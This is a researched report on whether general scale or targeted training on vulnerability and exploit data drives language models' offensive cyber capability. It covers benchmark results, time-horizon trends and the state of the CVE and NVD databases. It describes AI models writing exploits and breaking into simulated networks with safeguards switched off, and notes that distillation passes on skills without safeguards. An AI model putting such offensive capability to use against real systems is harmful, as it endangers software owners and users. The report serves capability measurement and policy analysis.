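# Scale or Vulnerability Data: What Drives AI Cyber Capability, and the Case for Training on Exploit Corpora

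## What cyber capability is and what could drive it

A language model's cyber capability is its ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and use those attacks against computer networks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were until recently poor at this. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested eight models on 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions. Without hints, the models solved only exercises that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest of the 40 had taken a team almost 25 hours.

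AI cyber capability then advanced quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May 2026, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reported that the same model could take full control of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, through 18 of 41 known flaws. In December, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network whose builders had not planted a way in, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes.

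Developers and their critics disagree about what drives AI cyber capability. It may come from larger and generally better models, which pick up security skills along with other skills, or from training aimed at security, much of it built on public records of past flaws. Sceptics add that people may simply be spending more money on looking for flaws.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry for *vulnerability*. Many are broader and also cover weak procedures and controls, but most describe a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

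An exploit is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a real security breach. A proof of concept is an input that only triggers the vulnerability, typically by crashing the program. A patch is the software maker's fix for a vulnerability. Attackers can use a published patch to find the vulnerability while many systems still run the old version. Security researchers call a vulnerability at this stage an N-day or one-day. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch for it exists. Known vulnerabilities are usually added to the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, where each has a CVE record with an identifier and a short description.

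### Three abilities

Vulnerability discovery means finding an unknown flaw. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Carrying out a whole attack means moving from machine to machine across a network until the attacker reaches their goal.

Cyber capability includes discovering vulnerabilities, developing exploits and carrying out whole operations. Suppose a woman is locked out of her house. Noticing that the latch on the kitchen window doesn't quite catch is discovery. Using the loose latch to open the window is exploit development, and she may fail at it even though she has found the flaw. The whole operation is getting from the kitchen to her passport, which is in a locked study whose key is in a coat upstairs. Someone who is good at spotting loose latches may be bad at opening windows with them.

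Models are uneven in the same way. The eight publicly available models in Lee and Brumley's test routinely reached the faulty code and crashed the program. Only one achieved arbitrary code execution, which means running instructions of the attacker's choosing, and only on one flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, stresses that a proof of concept does not show that an attacker could cause harm. Models also fail when they move from single tasks to a whole attack. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that builds security tests, describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

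The abilities also strengthen each other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research institute, suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms in discovery partly because it is good at writing exploits, and a working exploit proves that the suspected flaw is real. Still, an explanation that holds for one ability may not hold for the others, and much of the public argument does not distinguish between them.

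### Four inputs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of general text and code. Scale is the size of the model and the amount of general data and computing power used to train it. If scale drives cyber capability, security skill is a by-product of understanding programs well.

Targeted cyber training is any training stage in which developers choose tasks or data to improve a model's security skills. They can use an exploit corpus, which is a collection of past vulnerabilities with working exploits or demonstrations of them. They can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an automatic check confirms success. Security work suits this method because a program can often check for a crash or a captured secret.

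The third input is inference compute, the computing power spent while a trained model works on a task. The usual measure is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt:

p ≈ a + b · log₂(N)

Here p is the success rate, N the number of tokens, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Each doubling of the token budget adds b to the success rate, so a gain of 3b requires eight times the tokens. The relation must eventually flatten because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Later AISI work, summarised in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, found that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. It also found that a task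 that takes a human a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. Tests with a small token budget therefore underestimate ability on long tasks, which matter most for real attacks. Even so, long runs can be inexpensive. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

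The last possible driver is the scaffold, the software around a model that determines what the model examines, gives it tools and checks its output. Its effect varies a good deal. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a richer terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved but GPT-4o got worse.

Scale and data, the two sides of the dispute, overlap. A larger training run normally takes in more text, some of it about security, so a developer can give a model more vulnerability data just by scaling it up. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, a test built on 1,507 past vulnerabilities, point out that pretraining data may include the programs in their test and even the reports of their flaws, which is also a concern for the validity of such tests. Targeted training, in turn, starts from a pretrained model and depends on what that model already understands.

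Training on ordinary programming is a further complication because it is more specific than pretraining, yet nobody chose its tasks for security. CyberGym tested three models that researchers had tuned to repair ordinary software bugs. All three scored under 2%, while the best general model of the time scored 11.9%. This comparison cannot establish whether coding skill carries over to security, because the three models were also fairly small, and their low scores could come from their narrow training, their size, or both.

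### The question as a counterfactual

"What drives cyber capability?" becomes answerable once it takes this form: if one input were removed and the rest kept, how much ability would be lost? Let A(S, T, C, F) be a model's success rate on some test, given its scale S, targeted training T, inference compute C and scaffold F. The contribution of targeted training is then

A(S, T, C, F) − A(S, 0, C, F)

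and similarly for the other inputs. Scale needs a different baseline, because a model with no pretraining at all can do nothing. The sensible comparison there is with a smaller amount, such as a tenth.

These losses do not add up to 100%, as an experiment on scaffolds shows. *Incalmo* is a scaffold for attacks on simulated networks that lets the model plan in broad steps and leaves the detailed commands to specialised helper programs. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a June 2026 guide to such tests, reports that ten models using it each succeeded in six to nine of ten networks, while the same models succeeded in none with an earlier scaffold. By the removal test, the scaffold accounts for all of this success, but so does the model, because the scaffold would succeed in none of the networks without it. When inputs depend on each other like this, it makes no sense to divide the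 credit into percentages, though one can still ask how much capability would be lost by removing each input.

How much the scaffold matters depends on the task and the model. The guide concludes from the Incalmo results that the scaffold matters far more than the model. That may be right for the models in the experiment, but it may not hold for later ones. In Lee and Brumley's test, Mythos Preview achieved its 18 full exploits with the same plain setup as every other model and none of its developer's own scaffolding. The task was different, so this does not refute the guide, but it does show that a strong model can accomplish a lot with little scaffolding.

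The phrase "the rest kept" also matters because some inputs can partly replace others. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute (about 1.4 orders of magnitude). Performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, so the top scores still require both training and inference compute. An attacker with a weaker model and a large budget can therefore recover some of the lost performance, but probably not all of it.

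Outsiders can swap a model's scaffold or cut its token budget and measure the result, but removing its targeted training requires retraining the model, which only the developer can do for the strongest models. The direct evidence is therefore best for inputs like scaffolds and token budgets, which are the least disputed.

The counterfactual question is easy to confuse with two others. The first is which input is scarce. General pretraining may be indispensable and still give no developer an edge if all the leading ones have plenty of it, while a modest contribution from expert-made exploits could decide who leads. The second is which input explains the latest jump in capability. That depends on what changed between two models, even if most of their ability comes from something else. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of two checkpoints, or saved versions,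 of Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The newer one also completed a second network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Ten attempts is a small sample, and AISI does not say what Anthropic changed. But if the two versions share their pretraining, as seems likely, scale cannot explain the gap between them, even if most of what both can do depends on it.

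### How the tests work

Each test sets what the model receives and what counts as success. Cybench uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. CyberGym requires only a proof of concept. ExploitGym, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, starts from a proof of concept and requires a working exploit. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards full control of its target. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for testing whole attacks.

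| Test | Builders | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Zhang and colleagues | 40 exercises, each with a task description, starter files and a command line | Finding the flag |
| CyberGym | Wang and colleagues | A description of a past flaw and the unpatched code | An input that triggers the flaw before the patch and not after it |
| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | 898 past flaws, each with code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw; no patch by default | Running unauthorised code to fetch a flag, plus a judge model's finding that the exploit used the intended flaw |
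| ExploitBench | Lee and Brumley | 41 past flaws in V8, each with a description and the patch; 300 turns | Up to 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to full control, all with automatic checks |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | AISI | A foothold in a simulated company network and a goal | Steps completed, out of 32 |
| Zero Energy (cyber range) | AISI | A connection to a better-protected network, no login details and a goal | Administrative control of the research systems |

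Small differences in setup can outweigh differences between models. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both include V8 flaws, and Mythos Preview was tested on both. It exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym, about a fifth, with the standard defences off. In ExploitBench it fully exploited 18 of 41, or 44%, with the defences on. The higher score under seemingly harder conditions is probably due to how the flaws were selected. Epoch AI notes that experts know or strongly suspect that the ExploitBench flaws allow full control, while ExploitGym includes many that may not. ExploitBench also supplies the patch and limits the number of turns, whereas ExploitGym sets a two-hour time limit. Within ExploitGym, turning the defences on cut Mythos Preview's total from 157 exploits to 45, according to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

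The ranges come closest to a real attack but leave parts of it out. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. It has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy adds automated protection on its machines, but nobody watches the network or responds. Zorz reports that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures what the models can do and is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from them.

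Discovery is the hardest of the three abilities to test. CyberGym can be run with only the code, but its main task is easier because it includes a description of the flaw. Earlier research on automated bug-finding recommends 30 runs of 24 hours for each target, which would be prohibitively expensive with language models. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovery in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Much of the evidence therefore comes from counts of flaws found in real software, which rise with the money spent on searching as well as with the model's skill.

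## The argument that general ability brings hacking ability

People who credit general ability with AI's hacking skills reason roughly as follows:

1. Finding and exploiting flaws takes code comprehension, reasoning about what a program will do in unusual cases, and persistence through failed attempts.
2. General training improves comprehension, reasoning and persistence.
3. A model with general training lacks nothing else that hacking requires.

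The conclusion is that cyber capability rises along with general ability, even if nobody sets out to raise it. The last premise is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it. Without it, general ability could supply most of the skills that hacking requires and still leave some out, just as practising the piano doesn't teach someone to play an organ's pedals.

The way Mythos Preview looks for vulnerabilities suggests that hacking draws on ordinary programming skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program with its source code on an isolated computer, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model worked much as programmers do when they debug. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it had a report or stopped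 without one.

One flaw it found was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. One part of FFmpeg could count higher than another part could record, so an unusual video file could crash the program. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing (feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes), but neither fuzzing nor human reviewers had caught this flaw. Spotting it requires understanding how two parts of a program work together, which programmers also need to understand to fix ordinary bugs.

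The evidence that general training improves these skills comes mostly from software engineering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the software tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. All four improvements should help a model that needs many tries to get an exploit working.

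Exploit development uses specialist techniques as well as reasoning, so it is harder to check whether a general model lacks anything it needs. Carlini and colleagues consider exploit development a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood techniques, and they credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". A model can have that knowledge only if its training text described past bugs. On this argument, vulnerability data still matters, but ordinary pretraining supplies enough of it.

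### Anthropic's claim and the tests behind it

The best-known statement of the argument came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They call the model's hacking capabilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and add that the same improvements make it better at patching flaws.

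Their most striking evidence is a comparison on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the test. Each attempt started from one of 50 categories of crashes Opus 4.6 had found, with five attempts per category, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone does not permit. If the 181 exploits come from these 250 attempts, as seems likely, the success rate was 72%. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a success did not amount to breaking into a real browser.

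The 181 successes are better evidence that Mythos Preview is reliable than that it can exploit many different flaws, because almost all of them used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably.

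A leap from almost nothing to 72% seems to call for a special cause, but steady general improvement can produce one. Suppose an exploit takes k steps and the model completes each step with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the exploit is then

P = qᵏ

With 20 steps, raising q from 77% to 98% raises P from about 0.5% to about 67%. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often retry one, but long tasks do magnify small gains in reliability. AISI's tests show the same effect. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. The gap looks larger if we count only completed attacks, because no model before Mythos Preview had finished one.

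Carlini and colleagues also report a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over what the program does next (tier 5).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
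|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors, but it took full control of ten targets, while they had never taken full control of any. All ten targets were fully patched, so the model could not have been repeating a known exploit for a flaw the owners had not fixed.

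Mythos Preview's largest gain was in exploitation, which may support the general-ability argument. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says the company deliberately avoided enhancements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation, when it improved an earlier model's security skills. If Anthropic kept to that policy with Mythos Preview, the model improved most at a skill the company was not trying to teach it.

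### Epoch AI's cyber index

Results from one developer's tests may reflect its choice of tests. Epoch AI therefore merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Such indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In its standard form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

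score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A fitting procedure chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can then be compared on one scale, as long as those sets overlap enough.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index values of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 2 to 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Both models were probably above trend, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

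The index mostly measures exploit development, so it cannot establish a similar jump in vulnerability discovery. It also mixes scores that allow one attempt per task with scores that count a success in any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and a set of 405 smart contracts that Anthropic compiled from real cryptocurrency thefts. The model scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks such as Cybench, which would hide any further lead.

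On the index, Epoch AI placed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview very close to GPT-5.5 and well below the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Like AISI's results for two checkpoints, this suggests that later training produced much of Mythos Preview's lead, even if a larger model made it possible. That training could have been in general coding and reasoning, as Anthropic's account implies, or in security.

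### How fast the length of tasks has grown

A single jump is weaker evidence of a general cause than a long trend. The usual way to measure the trend is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled human and record which tasks a model completes. They then fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

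where p(t) is the model's success rate on tasks that take a human time t, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Some testers prefer the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. The method is closely related to Epoch AI's, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out: it is item response theory with human time as a guide to difficulty.

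Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to five cyber benchmarks whose tasks take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon was doubling about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes. Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task and used estimates of how long the tasks take humans. He acknowledged both limits in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), which set out to improve on the study.

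This work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters helped set up in Australia. Its later study used timings and estimates from ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours with two million tokens per task.

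The horizons depend heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) entered AI systems in a hacking competition in March 2025 and found a horizon of about one hour, ten times Peters's figure for models from around the same time. But it compared them with the median contestant, who is slower than an expert, and teams had tuned their AI systems for the competition. For the same reason, the rise from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's three hours can't be read as growth in ability alone. Doubling times are safer to compare, because they stay the same if the human baseline is too slow or too fast by a constant factor.

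AISI made a separate estimate using its own tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. For comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's latest figures for software horizons, a doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023.

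| Measured by | Skill | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR | Software | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |

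Time horizons on cyber tasks have grown about as fast as those on software tasks, or a little more slowly, and growth in both has sped up. This is what one would expect if general progress in coding and reasoning were improving cyber capability. If targeted training had been the main driver throughout, cyber horizons should have grown faster than software horizons.

AISI also gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, so neither extra inference compute nor better surrounding software can explain the trend. The cause must lie in the models, which could have improved through general training, targeted training, or both.

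Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend, but the test could not measure how far. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 reliably completed five within the token limit and the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

Later measurements have relied on cyber ranges instead. Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in December 2026, which shows that capability kept rising after Mythos Preview, this time at another developer. However, a solved range does not give a doubling time.

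That month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A steady trend can still produce a step change in what attackers can do. At AISI's rate, the longest task a model can complete becomes almost six times as long in a year, enough to move a model from tasks that fill a morning to tasks that fill most of a working week.

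### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic says it did not aim its training at these capabilities, but the training data could still have included a good deal of security material. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, so it had evidently learned from such texts. They therefore put more weight on zero-days, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. However, it could still have learned from thousands of similar flaws.

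Security tasks could also have been part of general coding training. Programmers routinely track down memory errors, which cause many vulnerabilities, and capture-the-flag exercises suit reinforcement learning. A developer could include both in a broad set of coding tasks and still truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further and credits targeted training with most of the jump.

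Anthropic had done targeted cyber training before. In the 2025 post, it called its models' hacking skills by-products of building generally useful assistants, but said it did not want to rely on general progress alone, so a small research team worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.5 was cheaper and faster than Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, but did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten. It also found new flaws in 5% of CyberGym's projects, up from 2% for Sonnet 4.

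Sonnet 4.5 had improved in other ways too, so these scores do not show how much the team contributed. But Anthropic did have people working on cyber skills six months before Mythos Preview. If that model was trained on their data or tasks, "not explicitly trained" would describe Anthropic's intentions for it better than its actual training.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size or the make-up of its training data. The system card mentions a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

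Epoch AI's seven-month lead cannot settle it either. By Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how strongly each one predicts it:

odds after = odds before × P(jump | larger model) / P(jump | new training target)

Either a much larger model or a new training target could well produce a jump above trend. If the jump is about equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing the jump barely changes the odds between them.

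Evidence about whether general ability jumped at the same time would better distinguish the explanations. A broad improvement should raise scores on all kinds of tasks, while a new security target should raise cyber scores most. Anthropic found a broad acceleration. It built an index like Epoch AI's from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and compared how fast its best models improved before and after a chosen date. Improvement sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. The error bars for Mythos Preview are large because few benchmarks are hard enough for it, but the finding supports the general-ability argument.

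Mythos Preview is weaker evidence for scale in particular. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential. Better methods can raise general ability without a larger model, so Mythos Preview's hacking skills could be a by-product of general progress that did not depend on size.

Other evidence suggests that general ability rose more smoothly. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that the latest models continued a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. His main example was SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%,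 and Mythos Preview scored 93%.

A cause specific to security becomes more likely if coding ability stayed near its trend while cyber skills jumped. But SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to detecting a jump in coding ability, because scores cannot exceed 100% and even a huge gain would appear as a few points above the forecast. Meserole's other examples, of models that found real vulnerabilities in 2024 and 2025, show that discovery had been improving for some time, but Mythos Preview stood out in exploit development.

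### Does progress across developers point to a common cause?

Defenders of the general-ability argument can make their case without Mythos Preview, whose training is undisclosed. Several developers have made steady progress with different models, data and methods. It would be a coincidence if each had found its own way to train for security and all had improved at a similar pace. A common cause is more plausible, and all of them have been investing in general coding and reasoning. Open-weight models have progressed too. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

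The open-weight models are weaker evidence than they appear because they may not be independent. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Meserole warns that distillation transfers the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. A distilled model could acquire hacking skills this way, regardless of how the stronger model got them.

Once Anthropic and OpenAI were both working on cyber skills directly, similar progress at the two companies could reflect similar security training as easily as general progress. Anthropic assigned researchers to cyber skills in 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) describes that model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

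OpenAI's figures for the model show how hard the two are to separate. The table compares it with GPT-5.2-Codex, its predecessor for coding.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | Cyber | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 38.2% | 64.7% |

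The cyber gain looks like the result of targeted training when compared with software engineering, where the score barely moved, but like part of a general improvement when compared with command-line work and computer use, where the gains were larger. Comparisons between models that differ mainly in their cyber training, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, are more informative.

The same figures contain some of the best evidence for general ability. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had no direct training in identifying vulnerabilities, though its general coding tasks may have included some security work. It still solved two-thirds of the exercises. Even if direct training produced the newer model's entire ten-point gain, GPT-5.2-Codex had already reached most of that model's score without it.

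## Public vulnerability databases as training material

Even without targeted cyber training, a model is trained on a great deal of text about vulnerabilities. Software makers, researchers and government agencies have published known flaws for decades so that people who run the affected software can protect themselves. How much a model can learn from these public records depends on their content and accuracy.

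### Who keeps the public record

The CVE list is the core of the record. MITRE, a US non-profit, has maintained it since 1999 with government sponsorship, now through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains how a flaw gets an entry. Whoever found the flaw contacts MITRE or a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within its own area. The authority decides whether the report describes one vulnerability, several or none before it assigns any identifiers. If the software's maker denies that the flaw is real, the entry can stay on the list, tagged as disputed.

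NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which typically copies new CVE records within an hour. For some records, its analysts read the references, search the web for more, and add the type of flaw, a severity score and the affected products. The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistakes that cause vulnerabilities, such as reading past the end of a block of memory or writing a password into the code.

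The rest of the record is scattered, and its contents are less uniform.

| Part of the record | Who keeps it | What an entry offers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | MITRE and the numbering authorities | An identifier, a description and at least one public reference |
| NVD | NIST | For some records, the type, severity and affected products |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw |
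| Advisories | Software makers | Which versions to replace, and with what |
| Patches | Maintainers of open-source projects | The change to the code that removed the flaw |
| Exploit archives, such as Exploit Database | Security companies and volunteers | A working exploit or a proof of concept |
| OSS-Fuzz results | Google | An input that crashed the program during fuzzing |

### The state of the programmes in 2026

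The CVE list is growing faster than its maintainers can process it. According to the CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), the list passed 300,000 records in 2025, and 502 organisations could assign identifiers by the end of March 2026, up from 23 in 2016. They published 15,176 records in the first quarter of 2026, or about 5,100 a month. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that the year's total had passed 67,000 by 18 September, which implies about 9,200 a month since the end of March. One forecast for the whole year is 96,000.

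AI is one reason for the growth. Numbering authorities reserve identifiers before they publish records, and the CVE Program attributes a 39% rise in reservations in a single quarter to AI-driven discovery. Models are therefore adding to the databases that later models will learn from.

NIST no longer tries to analyse every vulnerability submitted to the NVD. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue or that affect critical software or software the federal government uses. NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. *Share of published vulnerabilities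 NVD has rated* (Poleg) reports a fall from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by July 2026.

The numbering authorities fill part of the gap. In May 2026, about half of them (261) supplied both a severity score and a weakness type for at least 98% of their recent records. But sources can label the same flaw differently. *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (NIST, 2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of VulDB, one of the authorities. VulDB rated one flaw's effect on confidentiality as low, while NIST rated it as high because the available information listed no limiting factors. A model trained on such ratings learns partly from the raters' assumptions.

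The CVE programme nearly lost its contract in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that Congress was considering a proposal to formalise the programme in August 2026, and that officials warned against rules that could limit its ability to adapt. CISA followed in September with a plan for better records. The plan suggests measures of quality, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets or deadlines.

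Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, argues that CISA's plan to improve the CVE program ignores the main problem (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). He says a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. A program cannot reliably match such records to the code they describe, which matters for training as well as defence.

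The list also has gaps. In *nvd gives up* (2026), Jericho, a critic of the programmes, counts more than 800 exploited vulnerabilities that have no CVE identifier. CISA's catalogue listed 1,559 exploited flaws at the time, while the security company Flashpoint listed more than 7,000. If Flashpoint's count is right, anyone who used CISA's catalogue to label flaws as exploited or unexploited would mislabel thousands.

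### What one entry contains

Heartbleed, a famous 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, illustrates what a model can learn from a CVE record. Many websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. The record, CVE-2014-0160, describes the flaw in one long sentence. It lists the affected versions (1.0.1 through 1.0.1f), the feature that mishandled certain messages, and two source files, and it states that a remote attacker could read private data from the computer's memory. The NVD adds the weakness type (an out-of-bounds read), a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and a list of affected products.

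The record does not contain the faulty code, the patch or an input that triggers the flaw, though some of its many references lead to them. It also leaves out how researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently discovered the flaw, including where they looked, what made them suspicious and which earlier guesses were wrong.

Heartbleed is also far better documented than most flaws. A valid record needs only an identifier, a description and one public reference, and most records include no working exploit or other proof that an attacker could use the flaw.

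Some newer records are more exact. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31712* (2026) reproduces a Linux flaw's record, which lists the affected versions as ranges of commits (saved states of a project's code). A reader can look up the commit that ends a range and see the patch. The patch shows what was wrong, but not how someone noticed the flaw or what an attacker could have done with it.

### Three uses in training

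The simplest use of the record is as pretraining text. The model trains on descriptions, advisories, patches and researchers' write-ups along with the rest of its data, and nobody has to label or check them. A model without targeted training probably gets most of its knowledge of past bugs this way. It learns what kinds of flaws exist, where they tend to occur and how people have fixed them.

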